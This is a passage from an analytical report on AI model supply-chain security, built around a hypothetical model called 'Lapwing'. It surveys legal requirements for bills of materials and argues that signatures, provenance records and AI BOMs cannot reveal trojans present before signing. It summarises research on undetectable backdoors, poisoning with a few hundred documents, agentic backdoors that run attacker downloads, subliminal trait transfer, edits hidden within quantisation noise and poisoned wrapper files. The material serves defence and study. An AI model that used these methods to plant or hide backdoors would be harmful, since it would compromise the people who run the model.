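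The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Publishers can't all have left out the intended use, because stating it is one of the main purposes of a model card. Several of the fields that were always empty, such as "autonomyType" and "informationAboutTraining", have names from SPDX's AI fields, although the generator writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The 19.51% for model cards therefore probably understates what publishers have written, by an unknown amount.

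The score also measures only whether somebody filled in a field. If Lapwing's developer listed only one of its two datasets, or invented one, the dataset field would still count as present. The 269 models with the top score included many quantised copies in GGUF format, and some well-documented copies come from people who had no part in training the original. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to assume that an AI BOM is complete just because it exists, and they say their results don't assess a model's quality or safety.

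### What the law and buyers ask for

As of December 2026, the general legal duties mostly concern ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The required SBOM covers the software in an AI product but not its training data.

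The EU's AI Act requires more information about models but does not prescribe a bill of materials. Under Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV, providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation and give information to the organisations that use the systems. Morgan Lewis finds that these requirements partly overlap with the G7 fields, so an AI BOM could help a provider comply. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

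In the United States, the clearest binding requirement applies to medical devices. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for "cyber devices" to submit an SBOM. The Food and Drug Administration has indicated that it may refuse to accept an application with a deficient list. If the hospital version of Lapwing became part of such a device, the vendor would have to list its software components, but the statute does not mention datasets.

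Federal purchasing rules have become looser. A 2021 executive order led agencies to collect security statements from software suppliers and, in some cases, software bills of materials. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memoranda that required those statements and let each agency decide what to require based on risk. The executive order remains in force.

The Commerce Department also weakened a proposed requirement in its rule on connected vehicles. It had proposed that importers and carmakers file a bill of materials every year, but they objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule instead requires them to certify that they have examined their suppliers and to keep supporting documents, which may include a bill of materials, in case the department asks for them.

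A newer clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, covers federal purchases of large language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Contractors must make their best efforts to vet subcontractors, report serious violations within 72 hours, document their compliance and help agencies configure the model. None of these duties is to supply an AI BOM, though a contractor might use one to document its checks.

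The Defense Department may go further. The research organisation LawAI reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop a standard way to assess its AI models and guidelines for buying new ones. In June 2026, Representative Bynum of Oregon proposed barring the department from buying AI unless the contractor first submits an AI bill of materials (Bynum, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Contractors would also have to supply an updated list within 48 hours of a request. The list would give each dataset's origin, processing history, country and "integrity reference", and each model's lineage and licence. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. It would require enough detail for the department to assess newly discovered risks quickly, but it doesn't describe how the department would check a contractor's dataset list against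 the data actually used in training.

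## The objection that a trojan can be there before the file is signed

Someone could verify the developer's signature, the training platform's record and the file's digest in the AI BOM for the hospital version of Lapwing without running the model. This evidence concerns the bytes of the files, the people who vouched for them, or what somebody recorded about the training. A trojan is a behavior of the model, which these checks don't test. If a trojan was already in the weights when the developer signed them, the signature protects it from tampering just as it protects the rest of the weights.

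### The argument in steps

1. A signature check uses only the files' bytes, the signature and the signer's identity. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves.
2. Provenance and an AI BOM depend on what the training platform or the publisher recorded. A trojan appears in neither, because whoever planted it kept it secret.
3. Suppose the developer could have released either of two versions of Lapwing, one clean and one with a trojan, using the same process and the same login. Either version would have a valid signature, valid provenance, a complete AI BOM and the developer's badge.
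4. Evidence that would look equally good in both cases can't help a user work out which version they have.

The records for the clean and trojaned versions would list different digests for the weights, and for the datasets too if the trojan came from the training data. But a digest only helps someone who knows what it should be. Here the user gets the expected digest from the developer, who released the trojaned version as the real one.

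Signatures and training records could still help indirectly, because a developer that provides them may also be more careful about its data and staff. A model from an unknown developer might therefore be a slightly safer choice if it has full records. This is weak evidence, because a dishonest developer can produce the same records with little extra effort.

### SolarWinds

Attackers have exploited this gap in ordinary software. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that attackers had hidden a trojan (in the older sense of disguised malware) in Orion's updates and used it to get into organisations around the world.

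The malicious code was in a genuine Orion component. According to the security training organisation SANS, the file had a digital signature from "Solarwinds Worldwide, LLC", and customers received it through SolarWinds's real update site. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* states that a legitimate SolarWinds installer put it on their machines. Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, dates the first deliveries to March 2020, about nine months before the disclosure. A customer who checked the signature during those months would have found the right signer and a file unaltered since signing.

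Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes almost 4,000 lines of code that attackers added to SolarWinds software. Microsoft inferred that the attackers had got into SolarWinds' development or distribution systems and inserted the code before the last stages of the build, which include signing. They seem to have practised as early as October 2019 by adding empty pieces of code.

The SolarWinds attack is a close precedent for signatures but a looser one for provenance. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists tampering with the build process among the threats that its build levels directly address, so a hardened build platform might have stopped the attack. It would not have helped if SolarWinds itself had written the malicious code. Models are also harder to investigate after an attack. Once analysts knew which Orion file to examine, they could read the code and describe what it did, but nobody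 can read 7 billion weights that way.

### Four ways in

A trojan can get into a model in four ways before the model is signed. The publisher can plant it, an insider can add it without the publisher's knowledge, someone can poison the training data, or it can come from the base model. The table shows what a user would find in each case. It assumes that Lapwing's developer signs its releases, trains on a platform that meets Build L3, publishes an AI BOM and has a verified account.

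| How the trojan got in | Signature | Provenance | AI BOM | Verified account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher planted it | Valid | Valid, and lists the code and data that the publisher supplied | Lists whatever the publisher chose to include | Genuine |
| An insider added it | Valid | Valid if the insider changed the code or data, but doesn't match if they edited the finished weights | Looks normal | Genuine |
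| Somebody poisoned the training data | Valid | Valid, and lists the poisoned dataset | Names the dataset, with no sign of the poison | Genuine |
| The base model already had it | Valid | Valid, and probably lists the base model | Names the base model if the publisher filled in that field | Genuine |

Only one of the sixteen entries includes a failed check, and it depends on how the insider worked.

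### The publisher plants the trojan

SLSA's scope leaves out dishonest producers. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an early draft, describes trust in the producer as "an important but separate property from integrity". It gives the example of a popular software extension whose author sells the rights to it. Users who trusted the author would then depend on someone they hadn't chosen.

A publisher also has the best chance of hiding a trojan, because it controls the whole training process. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, in some settings, no practical method could find such a trojan. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved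 by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

One of their proofs covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the bank can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It relies on digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to authenticate models. The company builds a signature check into the model, and the model switches to the company's chosen answer only if one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Producing such an input without the private key is as hard as forging a signature, so the bank has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The construction is not designed to hide the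 signature check from someone who can examine the model's weights, so a bank that has them might notice it.

Another proof covers the case where the bank has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These networks have one hidden layer between input and output, with weights set by random numbers, and training adjusts only the output. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. For networks that use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Many cryptographic schemes meant to resist quantum computers rely on the same problems. For networks that use ReLU, a simpler and more common function, the proof assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem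 of spotting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

This proof is a direct problem for provenance, because the company could show that it had run exactly the right code on the right data and the model could still have the trojan. Someone would also have to check the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them.

Neither proof settles whether a backdoor in a language model like Lapwing could be detected. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof for a user with full access requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weights of a pre-trained model don't. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but their method relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, which is still impractical.

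In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) found a different weakness in the lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the company's secret ones, so the key gives the company no special power.

Their own construction fixes this and works for networks with many layers, under three conditions:

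- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers respond in a controlled way, so that a small change in their input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

Anyone with the trainer's secret can change any input substantially while the model still processes it almost as if it were unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such changes. If the first layer compresses the input enough, even a test with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. The training data and weight updates are the same as in honest training, and only the random numbers in the first layer differ.

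Standard language models learn their first layer instead of fixing it at random, so this proof doesn't apply to them either. The proofs show that having the weights, the data and the training code isn't always enough to find a trojan, but they don't show that one in Lapwing would be undetectable.

### An insider adds it

SLSA defines an insider threat as an authorised person making an unauthorised change. In this case the developer wants a clean model, so its own controls can help.

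Suppose one of the developer's engineers edits Lapwing's weights after training but before they are signed. The edit could be tiny. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* (November 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers planted a trojan in the model behind an AI agent by changing a handful of neurons. The developer would then sign the altered file, and the signature would be valid. But the training platform recorded the digest of the original weights, so users who insist on provenance would find that it doesn't match the file.

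An engineer who slips trigger examples into the training data avoids this problem. The platform computes the digest of the data it received, including the trigger examples, and signs an accurate record. Adding a malicious line to the training script would also leave a valid record, though SLSA's source levels give the developer a chance to catch it in review.

### Somebody poisons the training data

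An attacker can poison training data without help from anyone inside the developer. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and much of that text is collected from the public web, where anyone can publish a page.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to implant a deliberately harmless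 trojan that would make the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If clean and poisoned documents were the same length, that would be about one document in 620,000.

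The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their trojans would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text weakened one of them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful trojan through the whole process. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data in every later stage to build agents that run commands on a computer. The trojan made the agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program.

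With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters that an attacker had to plant. Both figures count a prompt if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so they overstate the danger of a single request. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

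In a training set of that size, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the trojan with the planted trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run. A useful trojan that survives the later stages therefore seems to need much more poison than one that makes a model output gibberish. But success rose with model size in every setting, and commercial models are far larger than the ones tested.

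After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for clean models of the same size, so ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. If Lapwing's developer published those scores in its AI BOM, along with the name and digest of the web dataset, these entries would all be accurate, and the developer could sign everything in good faith.

Poisoning has one theoretical limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples, which mark whether each input should set off the trojan. If the model can learn the trigger rule from such examples, a defender with the same number of examples and access to the weights can learn it too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no trojan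 that worked for the attacker but had a trigger rule the defender couldn't learn.

This helps an investigator much more than someone deciding whether to download Lapwing, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a user who has them already knows about the trojan. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that one exists. The result also doesn't cover a publisher who writes the weights directly or chooses the random numbers, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues.

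### Traits in unrelated data

Even someone who read every training document might miss the cause of a hidden behaviour. Developers often train a model (the student) on text that another model (the teacher) wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that developed a preference for owls after training on strings of random numbers.

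Draganov and colleagues note that the effect almost disappeared when the student and the teacher came from different model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirmed this with a teacher from the OLMo family and a student from the Qwen family. The student named dogs as its favourite animal 10.1% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher that favoured dogs, and 5.2% of the time afterwards.

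*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take in images as well as text. It found that preferences passed from teacher to student through unrelated numerical data, though the strength of the effect depended on the preference and the model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students could also pick up traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour could pass from one agent to another even after the training examples had been filtered.

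A model that is fond of owls shows it to everybody, so the fondness isn't a trojan. Draganov and colleagues, however, produced preferences that appeared only after a password. Their attack worked across model families, and none of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped it, not even having another model rewrite every example. But the attack needs a lot of influence over the data, so a few hundred planted web pages wouldn't be enough. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, and in the main experiments every example was poisoned.

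If Lapwing's developer fine-tuned it on such a dataset, the AI BOM could correctly describe the data as short answers to everyday questions. Even if the developer published the whole dataset, readers would find only those answers. The most useful entry in the AI BOM would be the teacher model's name, because the trait came from that model.

### The model inherits it

Most developers start with somebody else's model and fine-tune it, though Lapwing's developer fine-tuned its own earlier model for hospitals. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a fine-tuned model can inherit trojans from its base, even if its new publisher renames it, because fine-tuning usually changes only a small part of what the weights contain.

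Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a trojan without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted a trojan that made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Afterwards the trojan still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had no trojan before fine-tuning, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the trojan.

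Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but the usual training method can't change it. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a model would easily notice that it learned nothing. A trojan that survives some training while the model still learns, like the one in *MetaBackdoor*, is a more realistic worry.

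Records help with part of this problem. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* suggests applying SLSA to every dependency, and to the dependencies of those dependencies. That would expose a lookalike base model, which would lack the expected provenance. But if the base model's developer had planted the trojan or trained the model on poisoned text, every record in the chain would still be valid.

### How much a valid signature lowers the risk

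The value of a signature depends on how likely each kind of trojan is. Real figures are hard to get because undetected trojans aren't counted. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 copies of a model like Lapwing have a trojan added after release, and 1 in 1,000 has one added before release. A user who downloads a copy without checking it has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of getting a trojan. A valid signature from the expected signer removes nearly all the risk of tampering after release, which cuts the total risk by about two-thirds, to about 1 in 1,000.

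Now suppose that the risk from before release is 10 in 1,000. The signature then lowers the total from about 12 in 1,000 to about 10, a cut of only one-sixth. It removes the same 2 in 1,000 in both cases, but in the second case most of the risk comes from before release, and the signature can't reduce that part.

Signature checks help more when someone downloads from a hub full of imitations. If 50 in 1,000 copies there had a trojan added after release, and 10 in 1,000 had one from before release, a signature check would lower the total from about 60 to about 10. Few other precautions would do as much. Provenance could also slightly lower the risk from before release, since it can expose an insider who edits the finished weights.

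A signature can also leave users worse off if it makes them less careful. If safety tests caught a quarter of all trojans, the user with a total risk of 12 in 1,000 could lower it to 9 in 1,000 with tests alone, 10 with a signature check alone, or 7.5 with both. A user who skips the tests because the model is signed would therefore face a higher risk than one who tests an unsigned model.

### The advocates' answer

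Supporters of signing reply that it isn't meant to catch these trojans. Pearcy (2025), writing for HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, makes this case in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*. As an example, Pearcy explains that the SolarWinds malware went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. Users therefore need to scan a model's contents as well as check that nobody has altered it.

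The reply is fair. It is unreasonable to reject signatures for failing at a task they were never built for, and CoSAI's paper also says that producers have to test their models as well as sign them. But hubs' scanners can't find a trojan in the weights, so Pearcy's claim that signing and scanning together give "comprehensive protection against supply chain attacks" is too strong.

Google (2025) accurately describes checking a model's integrity and provenance as "a first step" towards trusting it. Google (2023) was less careful, naming data poisoning among the threats to models and then recommending SLSA and Sigstore as the protection. SLSA would only record the digest of a poisoned dataset, and Sigstore would help sign the resulting model.

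Claims about model signing are least precise in introductions and launch announcements. OpenSSF wrote that its specification lets organisations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models. The signature establishes integrity and can carry claims about provenance, but it doesn't check trustworthiness. According to Sigstore's introduction to the signing tool, users can check claims for themselves "rather than having to just trust the model trainer". They can check the files' digests, but they still have to trust the trainer about the training data and whether the model has a trojan.

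Red Hat writes that signing verifies that nobody has tampered with "the model and datasets". The signature covers a dataset only if the publisher included it among the signed files, and even then the data could have been poisoned before signing. Pearcy and Red Hat both describe a signed model as coming from a "trusted" source. A signature can identify the source, but the user still has to decide whether to trust it.

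## Whether the signed file is the file that runs

Suppose Lapwing's developer is honest, trained the model on clean data and signed the result. The signature still protects a user only if the signed files are the ones the user's computer runs. Advocates of signing say that if the user checks the signature just before the software loads the model, as CoSAI recommends, a pass means nobody has changed the files since they were signed.

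Critics accept the cryptography but doubt that it applies to most users. Liu and Tsai argue that people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantised copy that the developer never signed. Kliukovkin (2026) writes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that on company servers, where the original files are more common, the usual software downloads and runs models without checking anything.

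### Why the signature doesn't carry over to a quantised copy

The developer's signature doesn't cover the hobbyist's 4-bit copy of Lapwing, but the hobbyist could sign the copy. Users would then know who made it, but not whether the hobbyist had made it faithfully from the signed original.

A dishonest hobbyist could plant a trojan while quantising the model, and their signature on the result would still be valid. Adding a reference to the developer's signed release, as CoSAI suggests, doesn't prevent this, because the reference is only the hobbyist's claim.

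Liu and Tsai conclude that someone has to quantise the original again and see whether the digests match. Reproducible builds already allow this check for much ordinary software. When packages from Debian, a free operating system, are rebuilt under deliberately varied conditions, over 96% come out byte-for-byte identical.

### A census of 198 quantised copies

Liu and Tsai measured how far quantised models are from that standard. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that had no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the rest. To pass, a repository had to make the original weights and any calibration data available. It also had to record the version of the quantising program and the environment in which the publisher built it, including the compiler, the type of processor and some arithmetic settings.

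None of the 198 repositories passed, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so a publisher would have had to describe it on the model's page. Only 19 pages gave even the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program used for quantising, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. The original weights and calibration data were easier to find. By the more generous of two counts, 148 repositories lacked only the version and environment details.

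The environment matters because of how the program rounds the weights. It divides them into small blocks and stores a 4-bit whole number for each weight and a scale for each block. Multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight. The program searches for the scale with the smallest error, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks.

Two honest people can quantise the same weights with the same version of the program and get different files, because their processors may round differently. Some processors multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once. Others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. When Liu and Tsai quantised a model with 1.5 billion weights on an Apple computer and a Linux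 machine, the files differed in three of the four formats they tried. Repeating the job on the same machine always gave the same file.

A compiler setting that turns off the single-step calculation made all four formats match. In the one quality test, the setting did not measurably change how well the model predicted text. In July 2026 a developer proposed making it the default, but llama.cpp had not adopted the change by September.

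### Rebuilding eight files

A file may still be reproducible when its record is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories, each containing a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. All four came from one publisher, who discloses more than most.

The researchers first used only the information on each model's page: the version of llama.cpp, the calibration data and the name of the format. One of the eight files matched. They then supplied two settings that the pages left out: whether the program had used the single-step calculation, and the precision of each part of the model. The format's name doesn't settle the precision, because a file labelled 4-bit can keep some parts at 5, 6, 8 or even 32 bits, but they could read it from the finished file.

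| Files | Matches from the page alone | Matches with both settings, x86 processor | Matches with both settings, arm64 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copies of three Qwen3.5 models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8-bit copies of the same models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

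On x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers, the precision setting accounted for the whole effect, because the program already rounded twice by default. The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless because, in each file, one part of the model stored blocks of zeros as different bytes with the same numerical value.

The file that never matched is a more serious problem. The publisher had made it with an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the machine it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. Older copies may therefore be impossible to verify unless their publishers still know what machine they used.

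Calibration also makes it hard for an outsider to reproduce a publisher's quantised model. Many publishers run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, and use the results to guide the rounding. When Liu and Tsai repeated the measurements for one model on the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Quantising with their own measurements changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. An outsider therefore needs the publisher's calibration file, but a dishonest publisher could choose that file to steer the rounding. A digest would identify the file but wouldn't show that it was harmless.

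Even so, a patient checker could verify some of today's copies by guessing the environment. Liu and Tsai found at least three such files among the 198 but didn't try the rest, so the total is unknown.

### Hiding in honest differences

If untampered copies can differ, a checker who finds a difference needs another way to recognise tampering. Liu and Tsai found that moving between machines changed 0.22% of the weights in one 4-bit file, mostly by tiny amounts. Editing one of the stored 4-bit numbers typically changed a weight by about twenty times as much, so a statistical test could catch many crude edits.

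The test could miss small changes, though. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could alter about two million of them by one step each and stay within the variation that a checker would have to accept as normal. Far fewer edits could change the model's output. Liu and Tsai changed only the numbers that represent a single word, keeping each edit too small for the test to detect, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

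Rebuilding a random sample of the blocks doesn't help much either. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker changed 100 of them, a checker would have to rebuild about 800,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding a changed one.

Liu and Tsai therefore recommend requiring an exact match. Whoever quantises a model would sign a record of everything that went into the copy, including the digest of the original weights. Independent rebuilders would repeat the job and publish signed results in a transparency log, where users could check whether the copy matched. An open-source tool called ggufpacker already publishes such confirmations for copies made with it.

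### What an exact match leaves open

If a rebuilder reproduces the hobbyist's copy of Lapwing exactly, the user knows that the hobbyist added nothing while quantising it. But the copies would also match if the developer's original contained a trojan, because both were made from the same weights. An attacker can even build a model that misbehaves only after quantisation, and an exact rebuild would reproduce that behaviour too.

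### Files left out of the signature

A user who runs the developer's own release can have a similar problem if the signature covers only the weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this without changing the weights. They altered a wrapper, which is the code that puts a user's message into a prompt and formats the model's answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads.

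The altered wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the configuration file contained two codes. Each time the model answered, the wrapper checked that the marker matched one code and that the wrapper's own text matched the other. If both checks passed, it edited the finished answer, for example by adding a banner. Because the condition is split between two files, a reviewer or scanner that looks at one file at a time is less likely to spot it.

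On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. When a signature covered the weights but not the two altered files, the altered output still appeared in 75% to 82%. This drop is weak evidence that partial signing gave much protection, because the weights were genuine and a signature check would have passed. The paper attributes such shortfalls to the way programs display, parse or filter answers. Ordinary tests would have raised little suspicion, since six of seven benchmark scores changed by less than two percentage points.

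The attack is less practical than those numbers suggest, because the marker check needs a secret key on the machine that runs the model, and someone who only downloaded the files wouldn't have it. A simpler version without a key also worked, but a reviewer could detect it more easily. The edits didn't depend on what the user typed, so they weren't a trojan. Files like these can hold one, though, since Fogel and colleagues' chat template responded to a trigger phrase.

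Arif and colleagues point out that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, because any change to the wrapper or configuration file would make the signature check fail. But the user still has to check that the signature is from the right signer, since the malicious developer in the paper could sign the modified bundle too.

The model's signature doesn't cover a wrapper outside the release, such as a chat application or a company's own software, so the wrapper needs its own signature.

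### Checking when the model loads

Companies that run models for many users often use Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs across a group of servers. KServe is a widely used addition to it for serving models. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, explains that it usually downloads the model from online storage each time it starts a new copy of the service. He adds that KServe identifies the model by a name that can point to different files at different times, and doesn't check the files it downloads.

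Kubernetes can already refuse to start a program that lacks an acceptable signature, because the request to start it can include the program's digest. It can protect a model the same way if the company packages the model like a program, although current checking tools need extra configuration for this. In the usual method, the model download begins only after Kubernetes approves the request, so the approval step can't check the model's bytes and the downloader has to do it.

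Kliukovkin has proposed adding one to KServe, and other contributors were still reviewing the design when the study came out in July 2026. He measured what the hashing would cost on files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download with no check | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Compute the digest during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
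| Compute the digest after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards added 7% for the smaller file and 53% for the larger one, which didn't fit in the server's memory, so the server had to read it from disk a second time. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check itself, but the time that takes doesn't grow with the size of the model. At least for downloads like these, saving time is a poor reason to skip the check.

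An attacker who can replace a model in storage can also delete its signature, so in Kliukovkin's strict mode the service won't start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. He describes a milder mode, which only issues a warning, as a temporary step that provides no guarantee. He also wants the company's rule to name the expected model and version, so that an attacker can't substitute an old release or a different model from the same signer.

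A model can still change between the check and its use. In Kliukovkin's design, the verified files go into storage that other programs in the same group can reach, and a malicious program could alter them. If the model server restarts on its own, it rereads the files without checking them again. The storage is read-only for the model server, but the design's safety depends on the company controlling which other programs run in that group.

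### Hashing on the graphics processor

Checking the weights where the model uses them can narrow that gap. Large models usually run on graphics processors, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a tool that computes the digest after the weights reach their memory. The tool hashes many blocks of the weights at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best version of Gan and Ghodsi's tool was between 11 and 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function, with the largest gain for SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions, the tool was at most 30 times faster on the main test machine. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because the ordinary processor hashed the model as one long sequence, while OpenSSF's signing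 tool can hash pieces in parallel.

The best version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, which takes up about 8.6 GB, while the simplest version needed room for a second copy of the model. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, and Kliukovkin's larger file was about sixteen times its size.

This method checks the weights but not the chat template, the tokenizer or the wrapper, which run outside the graphics processor. A user who relied on it alone would be open to the attack that Arif and colleagues describe.

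Spoczynski and Melara (2025), both from Intel, make a similar case for models of more than 100 GB in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They write that graphics processors can cut the check from minutes to seconds, which would let companies repeat it often. Their design would also protect the check from someone who controls the rest of the machine, but that protection depends on a future Intel feature that extends a protected area of the main processor to the graphics processor.

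Their sample code can reopen the gap between the file that was checked and the file that runs. It reads the model file to compute the digest, then reads the file from disk again to load the model. An attacker who swapped the file between the two reads could get an unchecked model to run. A safer program would load the same bytes it had hashed.

### How often people sign

A user can check a signature only if the publisher made one. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) studied Hugging Face and three hubs for ordinary software, using data up to the end of 2023. Hugging Face offered signed commits, and only 20.2% of the signatures there were good, though that figure doesn't show how many models were signed. The figures were 68.5% at Maven Central, which distributes Java software, and 50.2% at PyPI, which distributes Python software.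 At Docker Hub every signature was good, because its signing tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad one.

The hubs' rules strongly affected how many people signed. Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly every package there had one. Signing fell at PyPI after PyPI stopped encouraging it. Well-known attacks, including SolarWinds, had no visible effect on signing at any of the hubs. This suggests that a requirement from Hugging Face would increase model signing more than another warning about trojans would.

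Those measurements are now history, because they predate the OpenSSF signing tool and NVIDIA's use of it on NGC.

In a more recent study of ordinary software, *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) examined 16.1 million commits by 71,694 developers. About 24% of the commits were signed, but GitHub automatically signs most changes that people make through its website. Without those changes, the share was about 5%. Only 6% of the developers who worked outside the website had ever signed with their own key, and 42% of those signers had made unsigned commits since their last signed one.

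The study gives reason for caution about automatic signing by a hub, as in the Kaggle prototype, though it doesn't measure how often people sign models. Automatic signatures can make adoption look high while giving little protection against a stolen login, since the hub would sign the thief's uploads too. Shittu and colleagues also point out that a missing signature is a useful warning only if the developer normally signs. If Lapwing's developer signed some releases and forgot others, a user who found an unsigned one couldn't tell whether an attacker had replaced it.

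## Whether records of training could rule out a trojan

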